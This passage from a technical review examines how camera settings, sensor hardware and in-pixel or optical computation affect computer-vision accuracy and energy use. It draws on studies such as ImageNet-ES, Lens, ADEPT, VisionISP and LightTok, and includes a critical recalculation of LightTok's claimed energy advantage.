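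The detectors being compared should have the same architecture and number of training images, and each should be pretrained on images in its own format. If the RAW detector uses an enhancement network, the sRGB detector needs one of equal size. Learning rates should be tuned separately for each format, since a rate that suits sRGB may make training collapse on linear data. Annotators should be able to consult a brightened RAW image as well as the finished picture. Every configuration needs several training runs, because LOD has only 430 test images and Buckler and colleagues saw results vary by two points between identical runs of their face identifier.

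Speed measurements need to account for resolution, because an ISP works at the sensor's resolution and a detector usually works at a much lower one. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* therefore measures delay on RAW images of 3840 × 2160 pixels, although its detectors train on far smaller ones. Speed can also differ greatly between learned processing methods. With RetinaNet on LOD, *SimROD* took 0.35 seconds per image and *RAW-Adapter* took 0.96.

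If the scores tie, the choice depends on practical factors such as hardware and retraining. Xie and colleagues point out that a detector for RAW images lets a manufacturer leave out the ISP, which saves hardware. But RAW formats differ between sensors, so a new camera may require retraining, a problem that *RAWild* (2026) tries to solve with a detector meant for any sensor. A standard ISP already hides many of those differences and produces a picture that a person can check.

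## Physical experiments with exposure and other camera settings

All the processing comparisons start from existing photographs, which don't show what a shorter or longer exposure would have recorded. To find out, researchers have to photograph the same scene again with different settings. Most of the physical experiments described here come from one group, Hyung-Sin Kim's at Seoul National University, so the papers are not fully independent evidence.

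### What each setting trades away

In the street scene at dusk, a sleeve pixel collected 100 photons, a wall pixel collected 400, and a pixel was full at 5,000. Suppose that exposure lasted 1/60 of a second, and that the pedestrian's walk moves the sleeve across the sensor at 140 pixels per second. Changing only the exposure time gives these values, with a signal-to-noise ratio that counts only photon noise:

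| Exposure time | Photons, sleeve | Signal-to-noise, sleeve | Photons, wall | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 s | 6 | 2.4 | 24 | 0.1 pixels |
| 1/60 s | 100 | 10 | 400 | 2.3 pixels |
| 1/4 s | 1,500 | 39 | 5,000 (clipped) | 35 pixels |

Raising the gain, which photographers set as ISO, collects no extra light and lowers the number of photons at which a reading clips. With 16-fold gain, readings clip at about 310 photons, so the wall clips at 1/60 of a second even though its pixels are less than a tenth full. Higher gain improves the shadows by recording them in finer steps. In an 8-bit image, one step shrinks from about 20 photons to about 1.2.

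A wider aperture collects more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. For a simple lens with focal length *f* and f-number *N*, focused at distance *s*, a point at distance *d* makes a blurred disc on the sensor with a diameter of

$$b=\frac{f}{N}\cdot\frac{f}{s-f}\cdot\frac{|d-s|}{d}$$

A 50 mm lens focused at 5 metres, on a sensor with pixels 5 micrometres wide, spreads a point 10 metres away over 10 pixels at f/5. At f/16 the point spreads over 3 pixels, but the sensor receives only a tenth of the light. A 5 mm lens at f/5 would blur the same point by a tenth of a pixel, so depth of field matters much less in very small cameras.

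Standard auto-exposure aims for an average pixel intensity of about 50%, according to *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025), which adds an adjustable lamp to a robot's camera. Different combinations of exposure time and gain can reach that target. In the example, 1/4 of a second without gain and 1/60 of a second with 15-fold gain give nearly the same average brightness, but the sleeve has 35 pixels of blur at the longer exposure and about 2 at the shorter one. Some cameras merge several exposures to capture a wider range of brightness, but the ISP typically merges them for a person looking at a display, as Onzon, Bömer and colleagues note in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (2024).

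Ordinary auto-exposure can be good enough. In the simulated street scenes of *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), auto-exposure that prioritised the centre of the frame did about as well on average as merging several exposures. The brightest parts of those images were typically about 500 times as bright as the darkest, a range that a single exposure could just about cover.

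### The same pictures under many settings

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues set up a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled camera in a dark room. They displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and photographed each one repeatedly, with the lamps on and off. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. They photographed the 1,000 test pictures at all 27 combinations of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). They also took five auto-exposed shots of each test picture under each lighting condition.

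They then ran existing classifiers, without retraining them, on the photographs. The last column gives each model's accuracy at the manual setting where it scored highest on the test pictures.

| Model | Parameters | Original files | Auto-exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
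| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With auto-exposure, ResNet-50 loses 54 points and DINOv2-g loses 10. For the two smaller models, auto-exposure gives worse results than the average of all 27 settings, some of which leave hardly any visible detail. The dark studio may be part of the cause, since a camera that brightens a dark room will overexpose a glowing screen. But ResNet-50 gained only 4.4 points when the lamps were on, so the darkness may not fully explain the loss.

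The real captures in ImageNet-ES lowered accuracy about as much as digital corruption did, but training on either one did little to improve accuracy on the other. The usual digital benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and brightness changes to finished image files. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned with only crops, resizing and flips scored 51.0% on ImageNet-C and 49.6% on ImageNet-ES. When Baek and colleagues added strong digital distortions to its training, it scored 57.4% on ImageNet-C but 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. When they instead replaced half the training pictures with real captures, it scored 55.8% on ImageNet-ES but only 51.8% on ImageNet-C. Those captures came from the same camera and screen as the test photographs, so part of the ImageNet-ES gain may be specific to that equipment.

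### Letting the model choose the photograph

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), the group introduced a method called Lens, which needs no labels and no training. The camera photographs the scene once with each candidate setting, and the classifier processes all the photographs in one batch. Lens keeps the photograph on which the classifier is most confident:

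$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \max_{c}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_M(x_{s,p})\big)_c$$

Here *x*ₛ,ₚ is the photograph of scene *s* with setting *p*, and *f*ₘ gives model *M*'s raw score for each class *c*. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the model's confidence. Suppose the model labels three exposures of a kettle "teapot" with 40% confidence, "kettle" with 75% and "kettle" with 60%. Lens keeps the second exposure and answers "kettle". If the model had labeled the first "teapot" with 90% confidence, Lens would have kept that one and incorrectly answered "teapot".

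Confidence is a crude measure of image quality, but it worked better than the alternatives the group tried, four scores designed to detect inputs unlike the training data. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet-ES, choosing photographs by confidence gave 73.8% accuracy, compared with between 47.2% and 53.4% for those scores.

A screen emits its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. The group therefore also photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting arrangements, producing a second dataset of 192,000 photographs called ImageNet-ES Diverse. The table below includes the best single setting for the prints, which the researchers chose by average accuracy across all twelve models and both datasets.

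| Model | Screen, auto-exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, auto-exposure | Prints, one fixed setting | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 51.8% | 81.2% | 21.8% | 42.2% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 38.2% | 43.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

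On average, Lens gains about 26 points over auto-exposure on both datasets. The paper's headline gain of up to 47.58 points corresponds to DINOv2-g on the prints, compared with randomly chosen settings, which gave 35.3%. Compared with auto-exposure, DINOv2-g gains 20 points on the prints. The largest gain over auto-exposure is 46.5 points, for ResNet-50 on the screen, and the smallest is about 9 points, for DINOv2-g on the screen.

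Choosing a setting for each picture explains little of this improvement. On the prints, one fixed setting for every model, picture and lighting arrangement comes within 1.5 points of Lens on average. On the screen, the best single setting for each model in the 2024 study did better than Lens for all eleven models that appear in both studies (80.1% against 78.6% for ResNet-50, for example). The result was similar for per-image ISP choice, where a fixed, tuned sequence provided most of the gain. Finding a good fixed setting requires labelled photographs from the place where the camera will work, which Lens does not need. A fixed setting can also fail when the light changes. In the 2024 study, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points at the same manual setting.

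Lens also needs time to take its photographs. The paper gives 2.41 seconds for all 27, and 0.16 seconds for the 18 with the faster shutter speeds. These figures equal the sum of the exposure times (9 × (1/4 + 1/60 + 1/1000) = 2.41 for all 27), so they leave out the time a camera needs to change settings and read out each image. With only the 18 faster photographs, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.6% on the screen but fell from 39.6% to 31.4% on the prints, which need more light.

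### Several exposures for a vision-language model

A vision-language model such as CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended sensor control to these models with a method called MVP, which uses the same 27 settings but combines several photographs.

MVP first makes 64 versions of each photograph by cropping and flipping it. It then compares the features in the first three layers of the image network with their usual values on ImageNet pictures:

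$$S_i=-\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\|^2+\|\sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_{s,l}\|^2\Big)$$

The means *μ* and variances *σ*² with subscript *i* come from photograph *i*, and those with subscript *s* come from ImageNet. *L* is the number of layers. MVP keeps the five highest-scoring photographs, which together have 320 versions. It then keeps the 3% of versions with the least uncertain predictions and takes a majority vote.

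This selection rule targets the main weakness of Lens. Im and colleagues examined the photographs that Lens chose from the prints and found that many of those the model got wrong had features far from the usual values. The model was confident about them even though they looked unlike its training data.

With auto-exposure, plain CLIP scored 49.0% on the screen photographs and 37.7% on the prints. MVP starts from a version of CLIP with tuned prompts, which scored 52.6% and 39.5% with auto-exposure and 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens. MVP raised the Lens scores to 87.9% and 67.3%. Without the selection step, voting over versions of all 27 photographs gave 87.3% and 66.4%, so the selection rule added less than a point and more of the improvement over Lens came from the vote.

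The test pictures come from ImageNet, which may favour a rule that looks for ImageNet-like features. Im and colleagues checked this with reference values from LAION, a collection of pictures from the web. Accuracy dropped by at most about 1.5 points on the screen and 0.5 on the prints. They recommend the method for static settings such as surveillance cameras, inspection and computer-assisted surgery.

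### The argument for adaptive sensing

Adaptive sensing means changing camera settings during use to suit the model. *AI Should Sense Better, Not Just Scale Bigger* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should give it the kind of priority that larger models and datasets now receive. Clipping, blur and noise destroy information before the network receives an image, and a larger network can only guess at what is missing. Better settings prevent this loss without retraining, and they suit robots and wearable devices that have no room for a large model. They can also be combined with better models, since every model in the Lens experiments performed better with adapted settings than with auto-exposure.

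Attempts to fix the problem after capture lowered accuracy, which supports this argument. Three methods that adjust ResNet-18 to its incoming images scored between 30.7% and 34.2% on auto-exposed screen photographs, compared with 39.2% for the unadjusted network. When Im and colleagues digitally varied the colour and brightness of such photographs for CLIP, accuracy on the screen dataset fell for all seven adaptation methods they tested.

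The position paper claims that EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million parameters, beats OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million, when the smaller model gets ideal camera settings. On the screen photographs, they score 83.8% and 79.1%. The researchers used the correct answers to find the ideal setting, but they chose only one of 27 settings for the whole test, which limited the advantage. With Lens, which doesn't use the answers, EfficientNet-B0 still scores 81.2%, against 79.0% for OpenCLIP-h with auto-exposure. On the prints, the two models are practically tied, at 45.9% and 45.5%.

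The larger problem with the comparison is that only the small model gets good settings. With its own best setting, OpenCLIP-h scores 94.7%, 10.9 points more than EfficientNet-B0. When both models use Lens, OpenCLIP-h leads by 11.8 points on the screen and 28.5 on the prints. Anyone who can change the settings for a small model can also change them for a large one. The comparison is still relevant to a device that can only run the small model, but it doesn't show that good settings can substitute for model size.

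The Lens study also has an ideal that chooses the best setting for each picture separately, and this one does benefit heavily from knowing the answers. It counts a picture as correct if any of its 27 photographs leads to the right label. If each photograph independently had a 10% chance of being labeled correctly by luck, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of the 27 was. Photographs of the same picture are far from independent, but the effect is still visible. On the screen, this ideal averages 95.4%, more than the 90.7% the models reach on the original files. The gap between Lens and the ideal therefore overstates how much a better selection rule could gain.

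In the position paper, Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks cover only image classification, that confidence is an inadequate measure of data quality, and that real-time use may run into bottlenecks. For changing scenes, they suggest switching settings only when a signal such as confidence drops, and learning from past choices instead of trying many candidates each time. They also accept that adapting the model works better when the scene contains unfamiliar kinds of objects.

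### Cameras that move

A car's camera cannot photograph the same moment at many different settings, so it has to use each frame both to detect objects and to choose the exposure for the next frame. In *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, Onzon, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained an exposure-control network together with an object detector, using detection errors to improve the exposure choices. Their method beat conventional auto-exposure by more than 6 points of mean average precision (mAP). The brightness range of real scenes can reach 280 dB, or 10¹⁴ to 1. Sensors that merge several exposures cover more of this range than ordinary ones, but Onzon and colleagues note that they cost more, have lower resolution and produce severe artefacts when things move.

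Yan and colleagues object that existing exposure controllers ignore the motion blur their settings cause. In *JOCA*, they extended the 2021 network to set gain as well as exposure time. During training, a genetic algorithm tries slightly different settings in a simulator that renders the blur, and the network learns to move towards the ones that work best. In simulated driving, their system scored 0.325 mAP, against 0.318 for an existing camera with the exposure network trained in the usual way. With four times the motion blur, the scores were 0.303 and 0.271. Their system also had a different lens, sensor and mounting position, so these comparisons don't show how much the new controller contributed.

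To test exposure control on a real camera in motion, Choi, Park and Kim (2026), in *Artificial Tripartite Intelligence*, mounted a phone on a small car that circled a track. On each lap of about three seconds, it had to identify one object beside the track. Fixed rules set the exposure time *E* from the phone's motion and light sensors:

$$E=\max\big(\min(T_{\text{acc}},\,T_{\text{gyro}}),\ T_{\text{light}}\big)$$

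*T*acc and *T*gyro are the exposure limits for the measured acceleration and rotation, and *T*light is the shortest exposure allowed in the current light. The rules then raise the ISO to compensate for a short exposure, up to a limit on noise. A learning algorithm also tries settings one step higher or lower and favours those that increase the classifier's confidence and, to a small extent, image sharpness.

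Over 400 laps with eight objects, the phone's own classifier was right 50.0% of the time with auto-exposure, 77.8% with the rules, and 80.3% with the learning algorithm added. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the rules, which use no feedback from the classifier. The 2.5 points from learning amount to ten laps and could be chance, although learning added 7.2 points with a different classifier. When the team repeated the learning experiment in bright light, learning brought only marginal gains.

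The team also replayed captured frames offline to test how the phone would do if it could send uncertain images to a much larger remote model. This combination was right 53.8% of the time with auto-exposure and 88.0% with the full control system, which also cut the share of laps that needed the remote model from 56.0% to 31.8%. Choi and colleagues list overconfidence as an open problem, as well as choosing settings for one camera that serves several models at once.

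A depth network doesn't choose among classes, so a robot that estimates distances can't use classifier confidence to judge camera settings. In *ADEPT*, Kim, Yang and Kim (2026) trained a small network to judge them instead. They drove a robot repeatedly along the same route with 16 combinations of exposure and gain, then matched frames that showed the same view. For each view, they used a depth camera to find which setting had led to the most accurate depth map. The small network learned to predict how much the depth map from any other setting would differ from the most accurate one.

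In use, the network scores each new frame without needing the true distances. A statistical model fitted to up to 48 recent scores then picks the next setting, with a cap on exposure time during fast driving and turns. Kim and colleagues tested this five times in each combination of three layouts and three light levels. ADEPT's average relative depth error was 6.1%, which was 14.6% lower than the 7.1% error with the camera's built-in auto-exposure. ADEPT had the lowest error in eight of the nine conditions.

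Two earlier controllers did less well. One that optimises a measure of image quality had a higher error than auto-exposure in six conditions, partly because its long search passed through settings that badly overexposed the image. Another, trained to help a robot track its own movement, did worse than auto-exposure in four. Kim and colleagues ran both with their original settings, so tuning them for this robot might have narrowed the gap. With ADEPT, each frame took 298 milliseconds instead of 206, including 59 to change the camera's settings, so the robot received 3.4 depth maps per second instead of 4.9.

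## Built hardware that measures, sends and computes less

Adaptive exposure changes what each pixel records, but the camera still reads every pixel and passes all the readings on. With 12 million pixels, 12 bits per reading and 30 frames per second, that comes to 12,000,000 × 12 × 30 = 4.32 billion bits per second. Recognition networks usually work on much smaller pictures. The network figures below assume three colours with 8 bits each, also at 30 frames per second:

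| Data | Values per frame | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readout | 12,000,000 | 4,320 |
| Faster R-CNN detector, 1333 × 800 | 3,199,200 | 768 |
| YOLOv3 detector, 416 × 416 | 519,168 | 125 |
| Typical classifier, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 36 |

The classifier uses less than 1% of the data the sensor produces. Software normally shrinks the picture only after the camera has used energy to digitise and send all of it.

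A wireless camera uses far more energy sending data than doing anything else. *Achievable Rate and Reconstruction Fidelity of FeFET-Based Compute-in-Pixel Arrays* (2026) estimates the energy of a sensor that mixes neighbouring pixels before digitising them and sends the results over Bluetooth Low Energy. Per pixel, the radio uses about 300 nanojoules, the mixing 0.09 and the digitising less than 0.001. The radio's energy use of 0.17 microjoules per bit comes from measured links, and the rest is calculated. At that energy per bit, sending the full 4.32 gigabits per second would take over 700 watts, though Bluetooth can't carry that much data. The same study found that simply merging pixels in 2×2 blocks needs half as much data as its specialised array. A wired link uses less energy per bit, but according to *Hardware-Aware Learned Representation Compression for Distributed In-Sensor Vision*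 (2026), the sensor's interface still dominates the energy per frame when no processing happens on the sensor.

### Which tasks need the pixels

If a picture 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 1,333 pixels, a pedestrian who was 60 pixels tall becomes 20 pixels tall. At a width of 416 pixels, the pedestrian is about 6 pixels tall, and at 224, about 3. A car that fills half the frame is still easy to recognise at any of these sizes.

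Mammograms show the same pattern. *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection* (Buyukdemirci and Saritas, 2026) trained 18 detectors at six resolutions, from 512 × 416 to 1600 × 1280 pixels. With nearly ten times as many pixels, the median mAP at 50% overlap rose only from 0.626 to 0.660. It rose from 0.367 to 0.441 for the smallest third of the masses, but by only 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones. These medians cover only the 57 of 108 detector-resolution combinations that scored at least 0.60 overall, so they may understate how badly some detectors do at low resolution.

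Resolution matters much more when every target is tiny. In *Detecting Small Space Objects for Space Situational Awareness with Collaborative Edge AI* (2026), going from 1,920 to 3,840 pixels raised one detector's mAP at 50% overlap by 138% and increased the time per image from 4.1 to 13.6 milliseconds. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) cites a 2019 satellite study by Shermeyer and Van Etten in which mAP fell from 0.53 at 30 centimetres per pixel to 0.11 at 4.8 metres per pixel. A car is about 15 pixels long at the finer scale and about one at the coarser.

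Shermeyer and Van Etten also used software to enlarge the 30-centimetre images to 15 centimetres per pixel, which improved mAP by 13% to 36%. Enlarging adds no measurements of the scene, so at least part of the benefit of a larger input comes from how networks handle small objects. A designer who sees accuracy rise with input size should therefore try enlarging the existing images before buying a sensor with more pixels.

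More pixels can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested eight methods of finding defects in industrial products at 128, 256 and 512 pixels per side. It measured AUROC, the percentage chance that a defective item gets a higher defect score than a good one. Three of the eight methods got worse between 256 and 512 pixels. One of them rose from 87.2 to 90.7 and then fell to 82.5, even though it kept getting better at marking which pixels were defective. Another of the eight improved at each step, from 88.3 to 91.6 to 94.1.

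Accuracy can also level off as resolution rises for reasons that have little to do with the scene. *MiLSD* (2026), a straight-line detector for microcontrollers, stops improving at about 256 pixels, where its output grid becomes as fine as the labels it was trained on. Memory use keeps growing beyond that, and the target chip has only 320 kilobytes.

For a camera that watches distant objects, the number of pixels a task needs also sets the range. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) gives the relation

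$$N=\frac{f_{px}\,S}{D}$$

where *N* is the object's size in pixels, *f*ₚₓ the focal length measured in pixels, *S* the object's real size and *D* its distance. Take a bird with a wingspan of 1.5 metres and an invented focal length of 10,000 pixels. If identifying the species takes 224 pixels, the camera can do it up to 67 metres away. If 112 pixels are enough, the range doubles to 134 metres. Detecting that something is flying there may take only five pixels, which the bird still covers at 3 kilometres. These are geometric limits, and haze, blur and the bird's pose would shorten the ranges in practice.

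### Fewer bits per value

Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues (2019), in *VisionISP*, reduced both the number of pixels and the bits per value between an ISP and an object detector. Their tone-mapping block first applies a learned gamma curve to brightness and then exaggerates local detail:

$$Y_{out}=Y_{LPF}+\alpha\,(Y'-Y_{LPF})$$

Here *Y*′ is the brightness after the gamma curve, *Y*_LPF is the average of the surrounding pixels and *α* is a learned strength. Finally, the block drops the lowest bits. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 108, with a local average of 104. Cutting 8 bits to 4 would put both on level 6 and erase the edge between them. With *α* = 3, the values first become 92 and 116, which map to levels 5 and 7.

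The team trained a detector from scratch for each version of the driving photographs in the KITTI dataset and measured its mAP:

| Bits per value | Bits simply dropped | With tone mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.694 | 0.791 |

Going from 8 to 4 bits barely reduces performance, even without tone mapping. At 2 bits, which leave only four levels of brightness, the tone-mapping block recovers most of the loss. However, the source photographs were already finished 8-bit images with a gamma curve. Dropping bits from linear RAW data does more damage in the shadows, as the 4-bit RAW experiments by Fatima and colleagues illustrate.

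A second block shrinks the picture with learned filters, which keep small details better than ordinary averaging. Halving the width and height and using 4 bits per value leaves an eighth of the original data. The detector scored 0.762 on these pictures, compared with 0.729 at 4 bits with both blocks switched off. The shrinking block also beat ordinary downscaling when the team froze it and trained a different detector on its output.

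Wu and colleagues write that their tone mapping can cut power consumption by a factor of four, but this figure is the ratio of 8 bits to 2, not a power measurement. Their blocks come after a conventional ISP, so the sensor still digitises every pixel at full precision, and any saving begins on the link to the detector. To save energy earlier, the hardware has to do some of the network's computation before or during readout.

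### Optics that perform the first layer

The first layer of a typical image network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the picture and adds up the weighted pixels. A lens does something similar when it blurs a scene with its point spread function (PSF), so an optical element with the right PSF can apply a kernel before the light reaches the sensor. The main candidates are coded masks, which block part of the light, and metasurfaces, flat plates whose microscopic structures delay the light. Since light intensity cannot be negative, a kernel with negative weights needs two optical elements, and electronics subtract one result from the other.

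In *Direct Kernel Optimization*, Almuallem, Weligampola and colleagues (2025) designed metasurfaces for a network that estimates depth from a single picture. They first trained the ordinary electronic network, then shaped each metasurface to copy one of the network's kernels. Training the optics and network together would have meant adjusting more than 400 million parameters at once. In simulation, their method had a depth error of 7.0 metres after 12 hours of training, while joint training still had an error of 11.0 metres after 240 hours. The comparison leaves out the all-electronic network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the optics.

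The size of this design is a problem. Its first layer has 64 kernels, and each needs a separate metasurface for every combination of three colours and two signs, which makes 384 metasurfaces. At 2.6 millimetres a side, they would cover about 25 square centimetres. Each one forms an image of 320 × 96 points. The sensor would have to take 11.8 million readings per frame, about as many as the 12-megapixel camera at the start of this section, so the optics would save arithmetic but not readout. The team built nothing for this study, although earlier metasurfaces made with the same simulator had closely matched its predictions.

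Some optical layers have been built, but their tasks are easier. *Target-depth sensing with metasurface-encoder integrated optoelectronic neural network* (2026) describes a fabricated 4.8 × 4.8 millimetre metasurface that changes the shape of each point of light according to its distance. An electronic network then identifies a digit and its depth. The researchers measured the fabricated metasurface's point spread functions (PSFs) and used them to generate the training images, so the network learned from images that included the effects of fabrication errors.

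*An all-optical convolutional neural network for image identification* (2025) goes further and does the whole classification with light, which it directs to one of ten detectors, one for each digit. The network identified 89.4% of 1,000 handwritten digits correctly in simulation, and the laboratory results differed slightly because of imperfect fabrication and alignment. Small electronic networks passed 99% on the same kind of digits in the 1990s. The optical network's accuracy reached 100% with two classes but fell as the number of classes grew, which suggests it would do worse on tasks with dozens of object types.

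### Computing inside or beside the pixels

In-sensor processing keeps ordinary optics and moves part of the neural network onto the sensor chip. The Sony IMX500 stacks 12.3 million pixels on a layer that contains an image signal processor, a neural network accelerator and memory. *Exploiting In-Sensor Computing for Energy-Efficient Earth Observation* (2026) uses it as a stand-in for a satellite camera that classifies each image itself and sends only the label. The chip still has to read the pixels internally, but it doesn't send the image to the main computer.

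*Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) does the same with a separate circuit beside a cheap 640 × 480 sensor. As the pixels arrive, the circuit converts them to grey and sums them in 8 × 8 blocks, so it stores only an 80 × 60 image. A fixed network turns that image into a decision of a few bytes. The pedestrian 60 pixels tall in the large picture would be just over one pixel tall here.

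Datta, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling ISP-less Low-Power Computer Vision*, proposed moving processing into the pixel array. Their sensor reads the red and blue pixels of each Bayer block and averages the two green ones by joining their wires, which produces one colour pixel per block without an ISP. A more ambitious version also computes the network's first layer in the array. Extra transistors next to each pixel act as the weights, and their sizes set how much the pixel contributes to a sum.

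They tested the idea on two tasks, using simulated RAW images. The easier task was Visual Wake Words, deciding whether a picture contains a person. A tiny network was right 89.3% of the time with ordinary processed images, 89.9% with in-pixel colour averaging, and 89.1% when the pixels also computed the network's first layer. The harder task was detecting the 80 kinds of object in COCO. Averaging in the pixels lowered mAP from 42.8 with ordinary demosaicing to 37.8, because it halves the width and height of the picture. The drop was 5.4 points for small objects and 1.8 for large ones.

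Energy use also depended on the task. Computing the first layer in the pixels cut the sensor's energy by 33% for the person task but raised it by 23% for COCO, whose network has more kernels in its first layer. These figures are projections based on a circuit simulator for the pixel energies and an earlier paper for the others. For COCO, the sensor also accounts for little of the total energy, because the rest of the network uses far more (the paper plots it in units 100 times larger).

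The paper's bandwidth figures look too favourable. It reports a 75% reduction for in-pixel averaging and a twelvefold reduction with the first layer included. But averaging replaces a Bayer block of four 12-bit readings (48 bits) with three 8-bit values (24 bits), a reduction of 50%. For the person task, the first layer turns four of these colour pixels into eight values. If each value has 8 bits, the chip sends 64 bits instead of the 192 bits of RAW readings, a threefold reduction. With the 32 kernels of a standard MobileNetV2, the output would be 256 bits, so computing the layer on the sensor would increase the bandwidth needed.

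### LightTok

The most widely reported recent device of this kind is LightTok, a prototype for vision transformers from Nanjing University and the National University of Singapore. It appeared in *Nature Sensors* in August 2026. Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and convert each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Each number is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels.

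LightTok computes these sums in the pixels. As the supplement to *Direct light-to-token conversion with integrated 2D photosensitive memory* (2026) explains, each pixel is a transistor made from a single layer of molybdenum disulfide. Light frees charges in it, and a voltage pulse pulls some of them into an insulated gate, where they stay. The pixel then conducts more or less current depending on how much light it received. To compute one number of a token, the chip applies a different voltage to each pixel and adds up the currents:

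$$t_j=\sum_i G_i\,V_{ij}$$

Here *G*ᵢ is the conductance of pixel *i*, which stores the pixel's brightness, and *V*ᵢⱼ is the voltage that represents the pixel's weight. If two pixels have conductances of 3 and 1 and the voltages are 0.5 and −0.2, the result is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Applying new voltages gives the next number without changing the stored picture.

The team built an array of 32 × 32 pixels. About 90% of the 1,024 transistors met all the team's electrical criteria, and about 99% stored light well enough to be usable. To test the sums physically, the team reduced one picture of an aeroplane to pure black and white and used patches of 3 × 3 pixels, with 30 numbers per token. The currents followed the predicted pattern but were slightly lower than predicted.

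Xinhua's *Chinese-led team develops energy-efficient vision chip* (2026) reports 87.3% accuracy in image recognition, close to that of ordinary software. The supplement's sample pictures come from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, so the task was probably about as hard as classifying those pictures. According to the supplement, the accuracy is based on the devices' measured response, which suggests that a computer calculated the tokens for the test pictures from those measurements.

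The energy advantage of "more than 10 times" in the news reports is a projection and covers only the making of tokens. The supplement calculates it for a future chip with 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 16 × 16. Two inputs, a current of about 1 microampere and a settling time of 4 microseconds, were measured in the 3 × 3 test. The rest come from data sheets, published surveys and circuit simulation. By this calculation, one weighted sum would take 1.74 nanojoules in LightTok and 24.9 in an ordinary sensor with a separate processor, a ratio of 14.3. If the ordinary sensor digitises 256 levels of brightness instead of 41, the ratio is 20.5.

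This calculation charges the ordinary camera for reading and sending the whole patch again for every sum. A token has 768 numbers, all computed from the same 256 pixels, so a normal processor would receive the patch once and keep it in memory. The supplement's reason is that both designs should finish one sum every 4 microseconds, but that doesn't require sending the same pixels 768 times. Using its own component figures, the comparison for a whole token changes completely:

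| Energy per token | LightTok | Ordinary sensor and processor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch sent again for every sum | 1,339 nJ | 19,137 nJ |
| Patch sent once | 1,339 nJ | 46 nJ |

In the second row, LightTok uses about 29 times as much energy as the ordinary design. The row understates the ordinary design's energy use, because the supplement bases the energy for arithmetic on the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and leaves out memory access. But arithmetic and memory access together would have to use about 64 times the energy assumed for the two designs to use the same amount. The published numbers therefore don't establish that LightTok has an energy advantage in this configuration.

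The chip must still send its tokens to the transformer, although Liang Shijun, one of the professors behind it, told Xinhua that it "physically eliminates data movement". An image of 224 × 224 grey pixels becomes 196 tokens with 150,528 numbers in total, three times the number of pixels. At the 12 bits per number assumed in the supplement, that is 4.5 times as much data as the 8-bit image. Speed is also a concern, because at 4 microseconds per sum and one sum at a time, one image would take 0.6 seconds, not counting the time to store it. Tighter wiring and parallel readout could shorten this.

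Miao Feng, the lead researcher, told the Global Times that the chip could reach the scale of existing imaging devices (Li, 2026, *Chinese team develops intelligent vision sensor*). The supplement assumes pixels 25 micrometres wide, compared with 1.55 micrometres in the Sony IMX500. At 25 micrometres, a 12-megapixel sensor would be about 10 centimetres long. *What Should a Sensor Output?* doesn't argue that every sensor should produce tokens. It also describes problems that appeared only in the full array. Summing currents had worked well in small groups of devices, but uneven devices, wire resistance and leakage distorted the sums at full size.

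### Cameras with a handful of pixels

Klotz and Nayar (2024), in *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels*, took the opposite approach and made the number of measurements as small as possible. Their camera has no lens. Each of its 24 pixels is a light detector behind a printed mask, and the detector adds up all the light that gets through:

$$p=\iint I(x,y)\,M(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

where *I* is the scene's brightness in each direction and *M* the mask's transparency, between 0 and 1. This is again the first layer of a network, except that each weighted sum covers the whole scene, as in the projective imagers of Ashok and colleagues.

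To design the masks, the researchers film the scene with an ordinary camera and train the masks and network together on the video. During training, they simulate the detector's noise and other detector effects. On an artificial task of counting up to ten patches, this reduced the error with four masks from 2.28 patches to 0.93, according to Klotz and Nayar's supplement. The researchers then print the masks on transparent film with an inkjet printer. Because real readings differ slightly from simulated ones, they record a second dataset with the finished camera and retrain the network on it.

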